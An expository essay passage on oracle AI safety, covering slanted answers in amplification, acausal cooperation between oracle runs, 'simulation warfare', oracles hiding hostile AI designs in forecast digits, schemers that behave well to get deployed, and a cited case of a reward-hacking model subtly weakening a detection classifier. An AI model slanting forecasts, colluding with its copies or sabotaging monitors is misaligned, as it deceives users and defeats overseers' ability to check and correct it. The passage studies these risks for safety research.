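An easier way to keep the oracle's subanswers from affecting its own target is to let *H* consult a different system. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes amplification this way. A less powerful system answers the subquestions, a user combines its answers, and a more powerful system learns to predict the result. The more powerful system then answers subquestions for the next one. Each system's predecessor supplies the subanswers during training, so the system being trained can't change them.

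In the transit example, the new system's average scores would be:

| | *H* consults an honest predecessor | *H* consults a slanted predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| New system gives an honest cost estimate | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| New system gives a slanted cost estimate | 0.65 | 0.825 |

The honest oracle scores 0.05 higher than the slanted one in both columns. But when *H* consults the same oracle that is being scored, the slanted oracle does better, averaging 0.825 against 0.70 for the honest one. This is again the difference between performative stability and performative optimality, with subanswers in place of the wider world. As with refreshed datasets, the protection against slanting lasts only if the objective ignores later rounds, in which *H* will consult the new system.

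Taking subanswers from a slowly changing copy of the model gives only partial protection. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a version of the model averaged over about 1,000 training batches because this seemed to make training more stable. The average follows the model, so a change in the model's answers still affects the targets it is trained on, but with a delay.

Another reader of the thread, Liam Donovan, asked whether using a different oracle for every subquestion would help. Hubinger replied that it depends on each oracle's objective. An oracle whose objective weighted the others' rewards as heavily as its own would still slant a subanswer to increase theirs, so separate oracles are not enough if they share an objective.

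One can test whether a target depends on the predictor by holding a question and everything attached to it constant, changing only the oracle's answers to other questions, and seeing whether the right answer changes. It stays the same when labels were recorded beforehand, when the oracle is used sequentially with a complete history, and when a computer checks a mathematical proof. In nested use the right answer changes, even if *M*(*Q*) is hidden, because hiding it only prevents the oracle's answer from influencing its own target, and all the oracle's other answers can still influence that target.

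By this test, nested use can also arise by accident, as when the surveyor telephones the estate agent without intending to take part in a training scheme. If the experts whose judgements count as right answers look things up with the oracle at work, they are consulting it on subquestions, even if nobody planned it. The same applies to Dai's forum entry if the people who write the posts use the oracle for research. One commenter raised a related concern, that another AI might have written some of the posts to manipulate readers, and Dai suggested predicting a private forum within a safety research team instead. The writers would then be easier to supervise, but the operators would still have to keep them from using the oracle while they wrote.

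## Cooperation between separate runs of an oracle

Under the current-question objective, an oracle takes every other run as given when it chooses an answer. But all the runs of one oracle use the same program, so if one run reaches a conclusion, the others will probably reach it too. Hubinger called this the biggest remaining issue with using such an oracle in the nested design, because the separate calls "might still be able to acausally cooperate with each other" by making people easier to predict.

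### Causal and acausal decisions

A causal decision-maker judges an action only by its effects, while an acausal one also counts what the action reveals about choices it can't affect. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal player defects even against an exact copy, because its move doesn't change the copy's move. A player who follows evidential decision theory cooperates, because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning is controversial and that many people have treated it as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to human players. It is more relevant to AI systems, which may share the module that makes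 their decisions.

The client from the two-question example can show how this affects an oracle. Suppose the client now asks one question a day. Each slanted answer costs its own run 0.05 and raises the next run's expected score by 0.12, by making an easy question more likely. Before it reads its question, a run can expect these scores:

| | Previous run was honest | Previous run slanted |
|---|---|---|
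| This run is honest | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| This run slants | 0.70 | 0.82 |

A causal oracle answers honestly, because honesty scores 0.05 more in either column. An acausal oracle that expects all runs to choose alike slants its answer, because it scores 0.82 if all runs slant and 0.75 if all are honest. Every run after the first then scores 0.07 more than it would if all were honest, although no run gives any weight to another's score.

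The runs don't have to be identical for slanting to be worthwhile. If slanting raises the probability that the previous run also slanted by *b*, the expected gain is 0.12*b* − 0.05, which is positive when *b* is above about 0.42. Kundu and colleagues use a similar number in a model of how AI systems play such games. Their *b* is the chance that another player would join in a change of strategy. When *b* is 0, their model gives the usual Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When *b* is 1, the players must adopt whichever common strategy is best for all of them.

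*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a starker example. Pressing a button gives a run a reward of +1 and the next run −10. A myopic agent should press it, but if every run does, each gets −9, whereas each would get 0 if none did. Runs that reason alike may therefore refrain, which here only requires *b* to exceed 0.1. The example matters for safety because a deceptive system also gives up reward now for more reward later.

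*IID vs Myopia* concludes that a myopic system can't use a decision theory that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. With such a theory, the system would in effect bargain across its separate decisions until it behaved as if it cared about all of them. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore lists requirements for a "dumb decision theory". An agent following it would always defect against copies of itself, cheat on acausal deals and never wonder which run it was. It would also never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because causal agents do worse in many such dilemmas, which gives them a reason to modify themselves.

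Current language models differ in how they handle these dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change happening by 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, and progressively less at higher scores.

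The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good. An oracle with the current-question objective could cooperate for the same selfish reason. But the experimenters told the models about the game and the similarity, while an oracle would have to work out both for itself. The models also cooperated much less in a game with more than two players, and an oracle may have thousands of runs. However, Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

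### Simulation warfare

In the 2019 exchange, Dai and Christiano discussed another way for one run to influence a second without sending it anything, which Dai called "simulation warfare". The first run relies on how it would score a simulation of the second. In the transit example, the run on the main question, *Q*, does better if the run on the cost question overstates the cost. Suppose the run on *Q* simulates the cost run in detail and scores the simulation 1 for overstating the cost and 0 for honesty. If the real cost run can foresee this but can't tell whether it is the real one, it has to allow for being the simulation. The real run would score 0.80 for honesty and 0.70 for overstating the cost, so overstating is the better choice whenever the run puts the chance that it is simulated above about 9%.

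Operators could instruct the oracle to assume that it is the real one, but a simulation of the oracle would include the same instruction.

Dai argued that this is a danger in nested use but not in sequential use, provided that each run first reads its question and then aims only to do well on it. In sequential use, an earlier run could help a later one only by getting it an easier question. Once the later run has read its question, it gains nothing by influencing the earlier run. In nested use, the run on *Q* commits to its answer before the subanswers that affect its score are generated, so it still has a reason to influence them.

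Christiano replied that a run that had not yet read its question could use simulation warfare to make earlier runs arrange an easier one. "Once you start unbarring all holds, stuff gets wild," Christiano wrote. Dai's condition excludes this case, so the two positions are compatible. They disagreed more about whether such arguments are useful, since Christiano preferred to ask what training would select.

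### Choosing before or after reading the question

Dai's condition also matters for the daily client. The table gives the expected scores before a run reads its question. If the question includes a complete history, the run learns from it whether the previous run slanted, so its own choice is no longer evidence about that. Honesty then scores 0.05 more, even for an oracle that reasons evidentially.

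An oracle might instead choose its policy in advance, as agents do under updateless decision theory, and stick to it whatever it reads. On the assumption that earlier runs follow the same policy, run *k* would then maximise

E<sub>*p*</sub>[*S*(*p*(*q*<sub>*k*</sub>), *Y*<sub>*k*</sub>)].

This is one term of *J*<sub>real</sub>. Earlier runs also used the policy *p*, so *p* influences which question run *k* gets. The oracle therefore has a reason to influence that question, even though its objective counts only one run.

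*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the conflict with two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the current run +1. The second gives the current run −1 and the previous run +10. A run that already exists does better with the first button. But the current run may be a simulation that the previous run is using to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing the second button makes its existence more likely. If the agent had to choose one policy for every run in a long series, the second button would be better, since each run would lose 1 and receive 10 from its successor. This resembles a problem in decision theory called counterfactual mugging, in which an agent is asked to accept a loss now because a policy of accepting it would have benefited the agent in a situation that did not arise.

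Reading the question first helps much less in nested use, because a run in the middle of a question tree doesn't yet have the answers from the runs below it. If slanting lowers its score by 0.05 but similar slanting by the runs below raises it by 0.12, the run still has an acausal reason to slant.

Sequential use can have the same weakness when outcomes take time to resolve. Rubi and Johannes consider cooperation between runs especially likely if the oracle expects more questions before the current one resolves. In the merger example, playing down the regulator's objections on Wednesday improved Monday's expected score by 0.09. Wednesday's run doesn't benefit directly, but it might still help Monday's run if its own forecast won't resolve until the following week, because helping is evidence that later runs will help it. To rule this out, each run must receive its score before the next begins,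 as the contest rules required.

Even a causal oracle may act for the benefit of other runs if it can't tell which run it is. In another version of the button example, pressing the button takes 10 points from every run after the thousandth. A run won't press it if it assigns more than a 10% probability to being one of those later runs. Similarly, if a run thought it might receive the next run's score instead of its own, slanting would raise its expected score if the chance of a swap were above about 29%.

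### Hubinger's zero-sum loss

Hubinger's response to acausal cooperation was to make the runs compete. Let *M*′ be a copy of the oracle *M*, and let *n* be the number of questions in the current tree whose answers erasures have hidden. The loss on question *Q* becomes

*L*(*Q*) = *d*(*H*(*Q*|*M*′), *M*(*Q*)) − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ<sub>*Q*′≠*Q*</sub> *d*(*H*(*Q*′|*M*′), *M*′(*Q*′)).

The first term is the original loss, and the second is the average distance on the other erased questions. The losses on all the erased questions add up to zero.

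Suppose three erased questions have distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their losses are −0.15, 0 and 0.15. If the runs cooperate to make people more predictable and every distance falls by 0.1, the losses stay the same, so no run gains. If cooperation lowers only the largest distance, from 0.4 to 0.1, that run's loss falls by 0.30 and each of the others rises by 0.15. No agreement can benefit every run, because lowering one run's loss always raises the losses of others. Hudson's joint scoring rules also subtract other predictors' scores, but those predictors all answer the same question.

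Making the losses sum to zero also creates a problem if the runs do reason alike. The loss rewards a run only for being more accurate than the others, so if every distance grows or shrinks by the same amount, no loss changes. An acausal oracle that expected all its runs to make equally large errors would therefore have no reason to avoid them.

Hubinger was unsure that the idea would work, because the sum includes only the questions that get erasures. This is a serious limitation when erasures are rare. If *Q* is erased and each of its three subquestions has an independent 1% chance of an erasure, there is a 97% chance that *Q* is the only erased question in its tree. Then *n* − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined. If operators dropped the second term in those cases, the original loss would apply almost all the time. Hubinger also called the fix "very artificial", since the subtracted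 term doesn't depend on *M*(*Q*), which matters for training.

### A different oracle for each subquestion

Using different oracles makes their choices less likely to be correlated, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two programs that play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading their opponent's code. CliqueBot cooperates only if that code is identical to its own, so even a formatting change prevents cooperation. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, and neither has to check that the other is a copy. An operator who used several oracles would therefore also have to stop them from predicting one another, for example by keeping each one's code secret from the rest.

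Armstrong described a much worse possibility in a 2019 post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two counterfactual oracles could each include in their answers the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. Hiding the design in the least significant digits would barely reduce their accuracy. Each oracle is rewarded only when an erasure hides its own answer, so it would give help when its answer is read and it gets no reward, and receive help when its answer is erased. Low-bandwidth oracles could do the same by combining many short answers. Armstrong added that oracles would not automatically do this, because it depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the precautions people take.

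An oracle that reasons causally can still have reason to manipulate people if another company's oracle reasons acausally. Suppose that an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.80 and that each oracle has a 1% chance of an erasure. If people read one oracle's design for an AI, the resulting AI arranges events so that the other oracle scores 1 for a manipulative answer and 0 for an honest one. Suppose also that the acausal oracle commits to sending its design. When an erasure hides the causal oracle's answer, there is a 99% chance that people are reading the acausal oracle's answer. The causal oracle then expects a score of 0.99 from a manipulative answer and 0.008 from an honest one. It therefore has reason to cooperate without reasoning acausally, as long as it can predict the commitment.

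Armstrong proposed a decision rule to prevent such deals. The oracle assumes that it, and anything that models it, will give a harmless default answer. It works out how the other oracle would respond, then chooses its own best answer to that response. Since the default answer offers nothing in exchange, the other oracle has no reason to send a design, and both answer honestly. The rule can fail if the other oracle convincingly pretends that it would send the design regardless. Armstrong also warned that an agent with this rule would try to design a successor without it.

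### Counterfactual oracles that learn from each other's forecasts

Oracles can also support each other's predictions without bargaining. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined one oracle that forecasts share prices and another that forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Both forecasts encode the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people read the share-price forecast, and the AI escapes and makes crop yields match the crop oracle's forecast. The same happens with the roles reversed in the share-price oracle's simulation, so each forecast is accurate given the other.

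The commenter suggested that each oracle should suppose that its own algorithm produces nothing wherever anyone runs it, including inside another oracle's model of it. The other oracle would then predict as if it were alone. To suppose this, an oracle would have to find every process in its simulation that computes its answer and delete the result. The commenter compared this to simulating a world in which every calculation of the millionth digit of pi comes out as 7. Nobody has shown how to define such a world precisely.

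The two companies that ask their oracles about semiconductor prices have a more ordinary version of the problem. Rubi and Johannes describe how the oracles' forecasts adjust to each other as a search for self-confirming predictions. One missing forecast matters less when there are more oracles.

Operators might try to have each oracle predict a world in which it didn't exist, but as the number of oracles grows, their forecasts still approach a self-confirming prediction. The company makes 6 if no forecast is published and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if one is, so a single oracle of this kind forecasts 6. With two oracles, each forecasts 7.8, because it expects people to read a forecast of 6 from the other. With three, each forecasts 8.88, and with ten, about 10.45, close to the self-confirming prediction of 10.5. Even a single oracle could produce such a sequence if it reasoned that people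 without an oracle would build one and ask it the same question.

Companies could avoid the problem by sharing one random draw, so that an erasure hid all their forecasts at once. Each oracle would then learn from a world without forecasts and predict 6. If two companies used separate 1% draws, they would hide both forecasts on only one question in 10,000. But sharing a draw requires rivals to coordinate and to recognise when differently worded questions concern the same outcome.

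Forecasts can also form a chain through time. One entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested asking an oracle to predict the most useful message its operators would send to their past selves after a week without its answer. If the operators consulted another such oracle during that week, its message could include information from a week further ahead, and so on. A hostile AI that arose at the far end of the chain could influence the message that people read today. The entrant later agreed that people would break the chain if they stopped using oracles for *N* days after an erasure on an *N*-day forecast. Other companies would have to stop as well.

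## Whether training produces the objective that was written down

The arguments so far assume that an oracle maximises the objective its designers wrote down, but developers don't install an objective directly. They choose data and a training method, which produce a model that scores well on the data. In the 2019 exchange, Christiano said that analysing the oracle's incentives felt like "a doomed game" and that people should "reason from selection" instead, by asking which models training is likely to produce.

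### Incentives and selection

Christiano objected to a common form of argument, which says that an oracle will not manipulate anyone because manipulation would not raise its score. The argument holds only if the oracle is trying to get a high score and that score is the one its designers intended. Christiano wanted arguments to show instead that some available model has a certain property and that training will find a model with it.

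Incentives don't reliably predict behaviour, in either direction. A model might slant its answers only after deployment, so that slanting never lowers its score in training and training doesn't remove the habit. Training might also fail to produce slanting even when slanting would raise the total score. In the two-question example, slanting lowers today's score by 0.05 and raises the next day's by 0.12, a net gain of 0.07. A method that adjusts today's answer using only today's score responds to the loss but not to the gain.

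Dai asked whether this was an argument against Armstrong's contest, which told entrants to assume an oracle motivated by one episode. Christiano said it counted against reasoning from incentives in general, most strongly where the incentives differ from what a plausible training objective would select. On this view, he found it hard to see why nested and sequential use should differ.

When asked which training method to assume, Christiano chose the usual one of gathering data, keeping the runs with an erasure, and picking the model that predicts them best. Christiano thought that even the erasures might be unnecessary, because a candidate model judged on data already gathered gets no credit for how its own answers would have influenced the outcome. Christiano also suggested studying a model that makes random choices about how to think and is trained by reinforcing the choices that precede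 unusually low losses. That would be closer to Armstrong's worry, because such training can also reinforce a choice that lowered the loss by changing the outcome.

Dai objected that picking the best predictor leaves out regularisation (the penalties and other techniques that stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data). Intuitions formed without considering it might be wrong about real methods, especially future ones that generalise better. Christiano replied that "the best model" usually means the best regularised model, and that adding a penalty is much like searching a smaller set of models.

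With a penalty, training minimises

Loss(*p*) + λ*C*(*p*),

where *C* measures something like the complexity of policy *p* and λ is the weight on it. If one policy predicts much better than the rest, a small λ changes little, and Christiano's reply is convincing. But if several policies predict equally well, *C* alone decides between them, however small λ is. Dai's point therefore matters a great deal here, because the three objectives can produce exactly such a tie.

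### Why fixed data leave the objective undetermined

Suppose developers train an oracle on *n* stored questions, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, whose outcomes people recorded before it answered anything. Its loss is

Loss(*p*) = −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *S*(*p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>),

and no answer can change any *x*<sub>*i*</sub> or *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. Let *V*(*x*, *a*) again be the expected score of answer *a* to input *x*. As in sequential use with a complete history, the current-question and fixed-distribution objectives pick the same answer to every input with a positive weight.

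The real-world objective normally differs because answers change which questions arrive. Here they don't. The oracle gets *N* questions whatever it says, and each input makes up the same share *D*(*x*) of them under every policy, so

*J*<sub>real</sub>(*p*) = *N* Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*x*)*V*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = *N* · *J*<sub>fixed</sub>(*p*).

Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. Three oracles, each with one of the objectives, therefore give the same answers to the stored questions and have the same loss. More data of the same kind can't show which objective an oracle has. Their answers differ only when a live client reads the answer about the start-up, because the oracle with the real-world objective then slants it.

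This derivation assumes that the oracle with the real-world objective can detect that nobody will act on its training answers. If it treated a stored question as a live one, it would slant the answer and score 0.75 instead of 0.80, and training would discourage this. Training on stored data therefore tends to remove oracles that slant every answer, but it can leave those that slant only when the question is live. A date in the question may be enough for an oracle to identify it as old.

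Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the set of goals consistent with the rewards in training the "training-compatible goal set". They assume that the agent learns some goal from this set and show that, under simplifying assumptions, it is still likely to have incentives to seek power. For an oracle trained on stored data, the set includes both maximising total accuracy and minimising total error. Two oracles with identical training records could therefore differ in whether they try to attract more questions or discourage them.

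Rewriting the loss may not help. Hubinger noticed this about the zero-sum loss, which was meant to stop runs from cooperating. The term it subtracts depends on a copy of the oracle, *M*′, and not on the answer that training is adjusting. If θ stands for the parameters of *M*, the gradient is

∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*(*Q*) = ∇<sub>θ</sub>*d*(*H*(*Q*|*M*′), *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*Q*)),

exactly as it was without the extra term. An oracle that understood the loss and tried to minimise it would have lost its reason to cooperate, but gradient descent would make the same adjustments as before. Hudson's zero-sum scores avoid this difficulty. In that design, a predictor's report can change the decision, which changes the other predictors' scores, and the training in Hudson's simulation gave the predictor credit for this.

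Hubinger concluded that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between a system that optimises for one episode and one that optimises across episodes. It is "mostly out of your control" whether a trained system cares about one step's reward, all the reward it will ever get or something in between. In Hubinger's example, an oracle that values its copies' rewards as much as its own would be very hard to tell apart, on the training distribution, from one that values only its own. Dai suggested that overseers might look inside a model and penalise any objective that spans several episodes, but didn't see how the less capable overseers at the lower levels of amplification could do this.

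### Whether myopia is the default

The three objectives can tie without being equally likely. A reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* commented that oracles would "obviously by default be myopic" and wondered why people spent so long on the alternatives. One of its authors replied that myopia was more likely than not under the training procedure they discussed, but that "there is no gradient pushing towards it" and no way to guarantee or test for it.

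These positions are closer than they sound. An oracle that thinks about future clients does extra work that doesn't improve its score on stored data, so a learner with a bias towards simple or fast computation may well favour a myopic one. But this is a reason to expect the myopic oracle only when both score equally well in training, and a different architecture or penalty could change the result. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will also produce causal reasoning by default, but acknowledge that a clever acausal oracle would behave the same way on the training examples.

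Another reader replied that myopia is easy to lose in practice, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word of a text that someone has already written. Its guess can't change the words that follow, so each prediction is a small version of the stored-data case. In training from human feedback, the model writes a whole reply and is scored on all of it. Its early words become part of the input for its later ones, so training can reinforce an early word for making the rest of the reply better. If the score covered a whole conversation, training could also reinforce a reply for what it led the user to say next.

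The reader who considered myopia obvious agreed that a network trained to imitate something non-myopic is unlikely to be myopic. That reader was thinking of a different kind of oracle, which receives a plan and predicts how it would turn out. But someone who builds an oracle from a chatbot starts with a system that has already been trained on scores for whole replies.

The word "myopic" therefore needs a unit of time. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an episode*, uses the "incentivised episode", the period over which outcomes directly influence the gradients. It may differ from the unit developers have in mind, such as a conversation or a game. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the incentivised episode. It also penalises a model that sacrifices reward within the episode for later benefits, though a model that behaves well only to get through training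 avoids this penalty. Longer episodes create pressure to care about later outcomes, but a model trained on month-long tasks still gets no gradient from events a trillion years away.

When an oracle is trained on stored data, the incentivised episode is a single answer. But Carlsmith describes a case where training favours a longer-term goal anyway. A company might reward a model now for actions that seem likely to maximise profit over many years. If the overseers judge these actions well enough, the model that gets the most reward may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. Similarly, raters who preferred answers that kept clients coming back could teach an oracle to care about future questions, even if they scored each answer separately.

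### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored these questions in a 2019 story about a machine called Predict-O-Matic, whose makers argue over what it will do. An intern worries that several predictions could be self-confirming, so the machine would have to choose among them. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations, and that its predictions could cycle or drift without ever becoming self-confirming. An economist compares the machine's internal workings to a prediction market, in which a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else foresaw.

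Demski later wrote that none of the characters was meant to be right. Demski agreed with Hubinger's point that they all discuss where learning ends up in the long run and ignore inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. For an oracle trained on stored data, this tendency determines which of the objectives it learns.

John Maxwell replied that the machine might be harmless because it would not know that it was the machine. Current learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, so a predictor could model a device called Predict-O-Matic without identifying that device as itself. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of how such a predictor could go wrong.

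One commenter doubted that training would produce the written objective. The commenter argued that learning favours simple models, and that a predictor with a separate model of its own prediction mechanism would store the same information twice. Using one mechanism for both would be simpler, but the predictor would then identify itself with the device. Maxwell answered that a predictor can share the mechanism without identifying itself with the device, just as someone can assume that everything that looks like a stapler works the same way without believing that all staplers are one object.

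Another commenter found that the disagreement depended on the training data. If the predictor was trained on stored pairs of situations and outcomes, both sides expected that it wouldn't look for self-confirming predictions. If it was rewarded for making correct live predictions, both expected it to find them. Maxwell considered live training reinforcement learning and had not been defending it. The commenter thought that people who trained a predictor on live forecasts might believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning. This mistake seems realistic because the records could look the same in both cases, with a list of questions, predictions and outcomes.

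A predictor can also drift towards self-confirming predictions without any model of itself. In one commenter's example, event A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and event B always happens when it predicts B. The machine estimates how often A happens and predicts A that often, without accounting for any effect of its predictions. If it predicts A with frequency *r*, A happens with frequency 0.99*r*, which is less often than predicted unless *r* is zero. The machine therefore ends up always predicting B.

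How fast this drift happens depends on how the machine learns. If it gives all past outcomes equal weight, halving the expected frequency of A takes about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many rounds as the machine has already seen. If each new outcome makes up a tenth of its estimate, the halving takes about 700 rounds. In both cases, the drift happens without the machine having any goal of influencing events.

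Maxwell (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, accepted that self-awareness was not the main issue and described other routes to self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose the machine has learned that some predictor, not necessarily itself, is always right. It forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising whatever seems implausible. A story in which the trusted predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the machine changes the prediction. People in the story then react differently, so it also changes the outcome. The revisions stop when the prediction and outcome agree. A search that kept a million stories and discarded the inconsistent ones could reach the same result in one pass.

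Maxwell suggested asking the machine to predict what would happen if people ignored its predictions and those of any other powerful predictor, and took no action. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but uses an instruction instead of an erasure. All of these routes involve the outcome of a prediction. None gives the machine a reason to slant today's answer to make tomorrow's question easier. For that, it would have to connect its answers to its later inputs in some way.

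Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, described how a predictor might make that connection by mistake. The system learns by filling in hidden parts of a file and later interacts with people. To predict well, it has to look beyond the next item. For example, recognising that a commercial break has started helps it predict the next television frame, but also implies a prediction about the next few minutes. Suppose the system assigns a high probability to giving reply X and a low probability to event Y, then infers that giving reply X would cause Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it instead lowers its estimate of X, it has chosen its output partly for its effects.

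In the comments, Byrnes added that a system might also favour outputs with unambiguous consequences. Suppose reply X has a 90% chance of being the right continuation but could lead to any of 500 equally likely conversations, while reply Z has a 10% chance and leads to only one. Each conversation that starts with X then has a probability of 0.18%, compared with 10% for the one that starts with Z. A system that picks the most likely whole conversation therefore gives reply Z, although X is nine times as likely to be right.

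A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that gradient descent would discourage such outputs. A strange reply may make later predictions easier, but it lowers accuracy when the system gives it, which is where the gradient acts. The objection is strong for any output that training scores in this way. It doesn't cover a search procedure added after training, such as one that compares whole conversations, or behaviour that appears only when the system interacts with people, if its training never included any interaction. Byrnes had once hoped that training a system purely to predict might be enough to make it safe. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes no longer thought much of the post that set out that hope and credited its commenters with helping to correct it.

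### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) develops Christiano's approach into a more general account. In their account, a pattern of computation gains influence over an AI system's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. When several patterns do equally well, other tendencies in the learning process determine which of them gain influence.

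Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that can do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers pursue reward or something else that closely determines whether training strengthens them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses this kind in more detail. Schemers pursue a distant goal and behave well in training so that they have influence later. Kludges are collections of narrower drives and habits that together earn a high reward.

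An oracle could be a fitness-seeker, which would give whichever answer got the best score. It could be a schemer, which might want a future full of easy questions and would answer accurately for now so that developers kept using it. Or it could be a kludge, which might just have a habit of reporting its estimated probabilities. If accurate answers always earn the highest reward, all three get the same training scores. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

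The tendencies that break the tie favour different kinds of system. Schemers have an advantage in numbers, because many different long-term goals would make a system scheme. Speed favours kludges, because following a habit takes less computation than planning. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect real systems to get the highest possible reward. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without finding tricks that would have earned them more reward, so they stay closer to how they behaved after pretraining. An oracle might report honest probabilities because it never tried anything else, even where slanting them would have raised its score.

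Christiano's approach also has limits. Mallen and Shlegeris say that their account would predict little if early training strongly determined what a model tried later. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motivations.

Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, draw a distinction much like the one between the current-question and real-world objectives. They compare a system that pursues reward only in the present episode with one that pursues it for a broader "self", such as every copy with the same parameters. The broader kind might come first, because training text usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual.

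They cite one transcript as weak evidence. Researchers had deliberately produced a model that exploited flaws in its reward, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier, even though nobody would apply it to that episode. As contrary evidence, they report that Claude 4.6 Opus occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with that conversation.

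Whether training removes a model's concern for other episodes depends on whether the episodes interact. In a method called confessions, a model finishes a task and then, in a separate episode, gets a reward for honestly explaining what it did. A model that cares about other episodes might cover up an exploit so that developers don't fix it, but it would lose reward for the cover-up. Several copies working on shared code create a similar conflict if each is scored on its own part. Woodruff and Mallen think current training mostly lacks such interactions but expect them to become more common.

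Developers can remove an oracle's opportunity to benefit from steering by keeping runs apart, as Armstrong's contest rules required, or by training on stored data. But either method also removes the situations in which an oracle that cared about later runs would reveal itself and lose score. If runs interact and each is scored separately, slanting lowers the score by 0.05 every time, and training can act on that.

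Interaction could also teach an oracle that understands its training to stop acting on its broader goal, so that training doesn't change that goal. Woodruff and Mallen think this is less likely than a real change of goal, partly because they doubt that models in the near future will be good at it. For systems that seek reward, they tentatively give a 55% chance that the system cares only about the present episode, 25% that it has a broader concern and protects it in this way, and 20% that it has a broader concern and doesn't protect it. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements and cover agents in general, but the last two add up to a 45% chance of a broader concern, which would give an oracle a reason to steer.

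Changing what training rewards may not ensure that it produces the written objective either. In *43*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner about myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. This method trains a system to choose each action for a person's immediate judgement of whether it is good, so a plan that exploits the reward over several steps earns nothing extra. For an oracle, that would remove any reward for getting an easier question. Mallen and Shlegeris argue, however, that supervising a system's steps instead of its outcomes does not make training favour schemers any less. A schemer can seek approval as readily as any other reward.

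Developers can test a finished model by offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants only that reward will accept, but a schemer has reason to refuse because it wants to be deployed. If developers discard the models that accept, they could keep the schemers, which are more dangerous.

A better test would make the motivations lead to different answers. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore trains the model further on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two goals conflict.

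Developers could adapt this to an oracle by training one copy on documents in which gloomy answers about start-ups lead clients to ask about water companies, and another on documents in which cheerful answers do. Both copies would answer the same question about a start-up. If the documents contained nothing relevant to that company's prospects, an oracle with the current-question objective should give the same answer in both cases, while one with the real-world objective should lean towards whichever answer it expected to lead to the easier question about a water company. An oracle with the real-world objective could still give matching answers if it suspected a test, so different answers would be stronger evidence of steering than matching answers would be of myopia.

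## Experiments on learners that can change their own inputs

To test whether a learner exploits its influence over its later inputs, researchers can build a small environment in which doing so improves its score. Krueger and colleagues published the first such tests. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. They distinguish a change in which inputs arrive, as when a client asks about a water company instead of a start-up, from a change in the right answer to a given input, as when a gloomy forecast makes a share price fall.

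In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way. For example, an oracle might raise its score by slanting today's answer so that tomorrow's question is easier. Training that adjusts each answer using only that answer's score hides this incentive. A different training method could reveal it, even if the developers kept the same scoring rule.

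A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive revealed by its training because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should pursue such an incentive.

### Two unit tests

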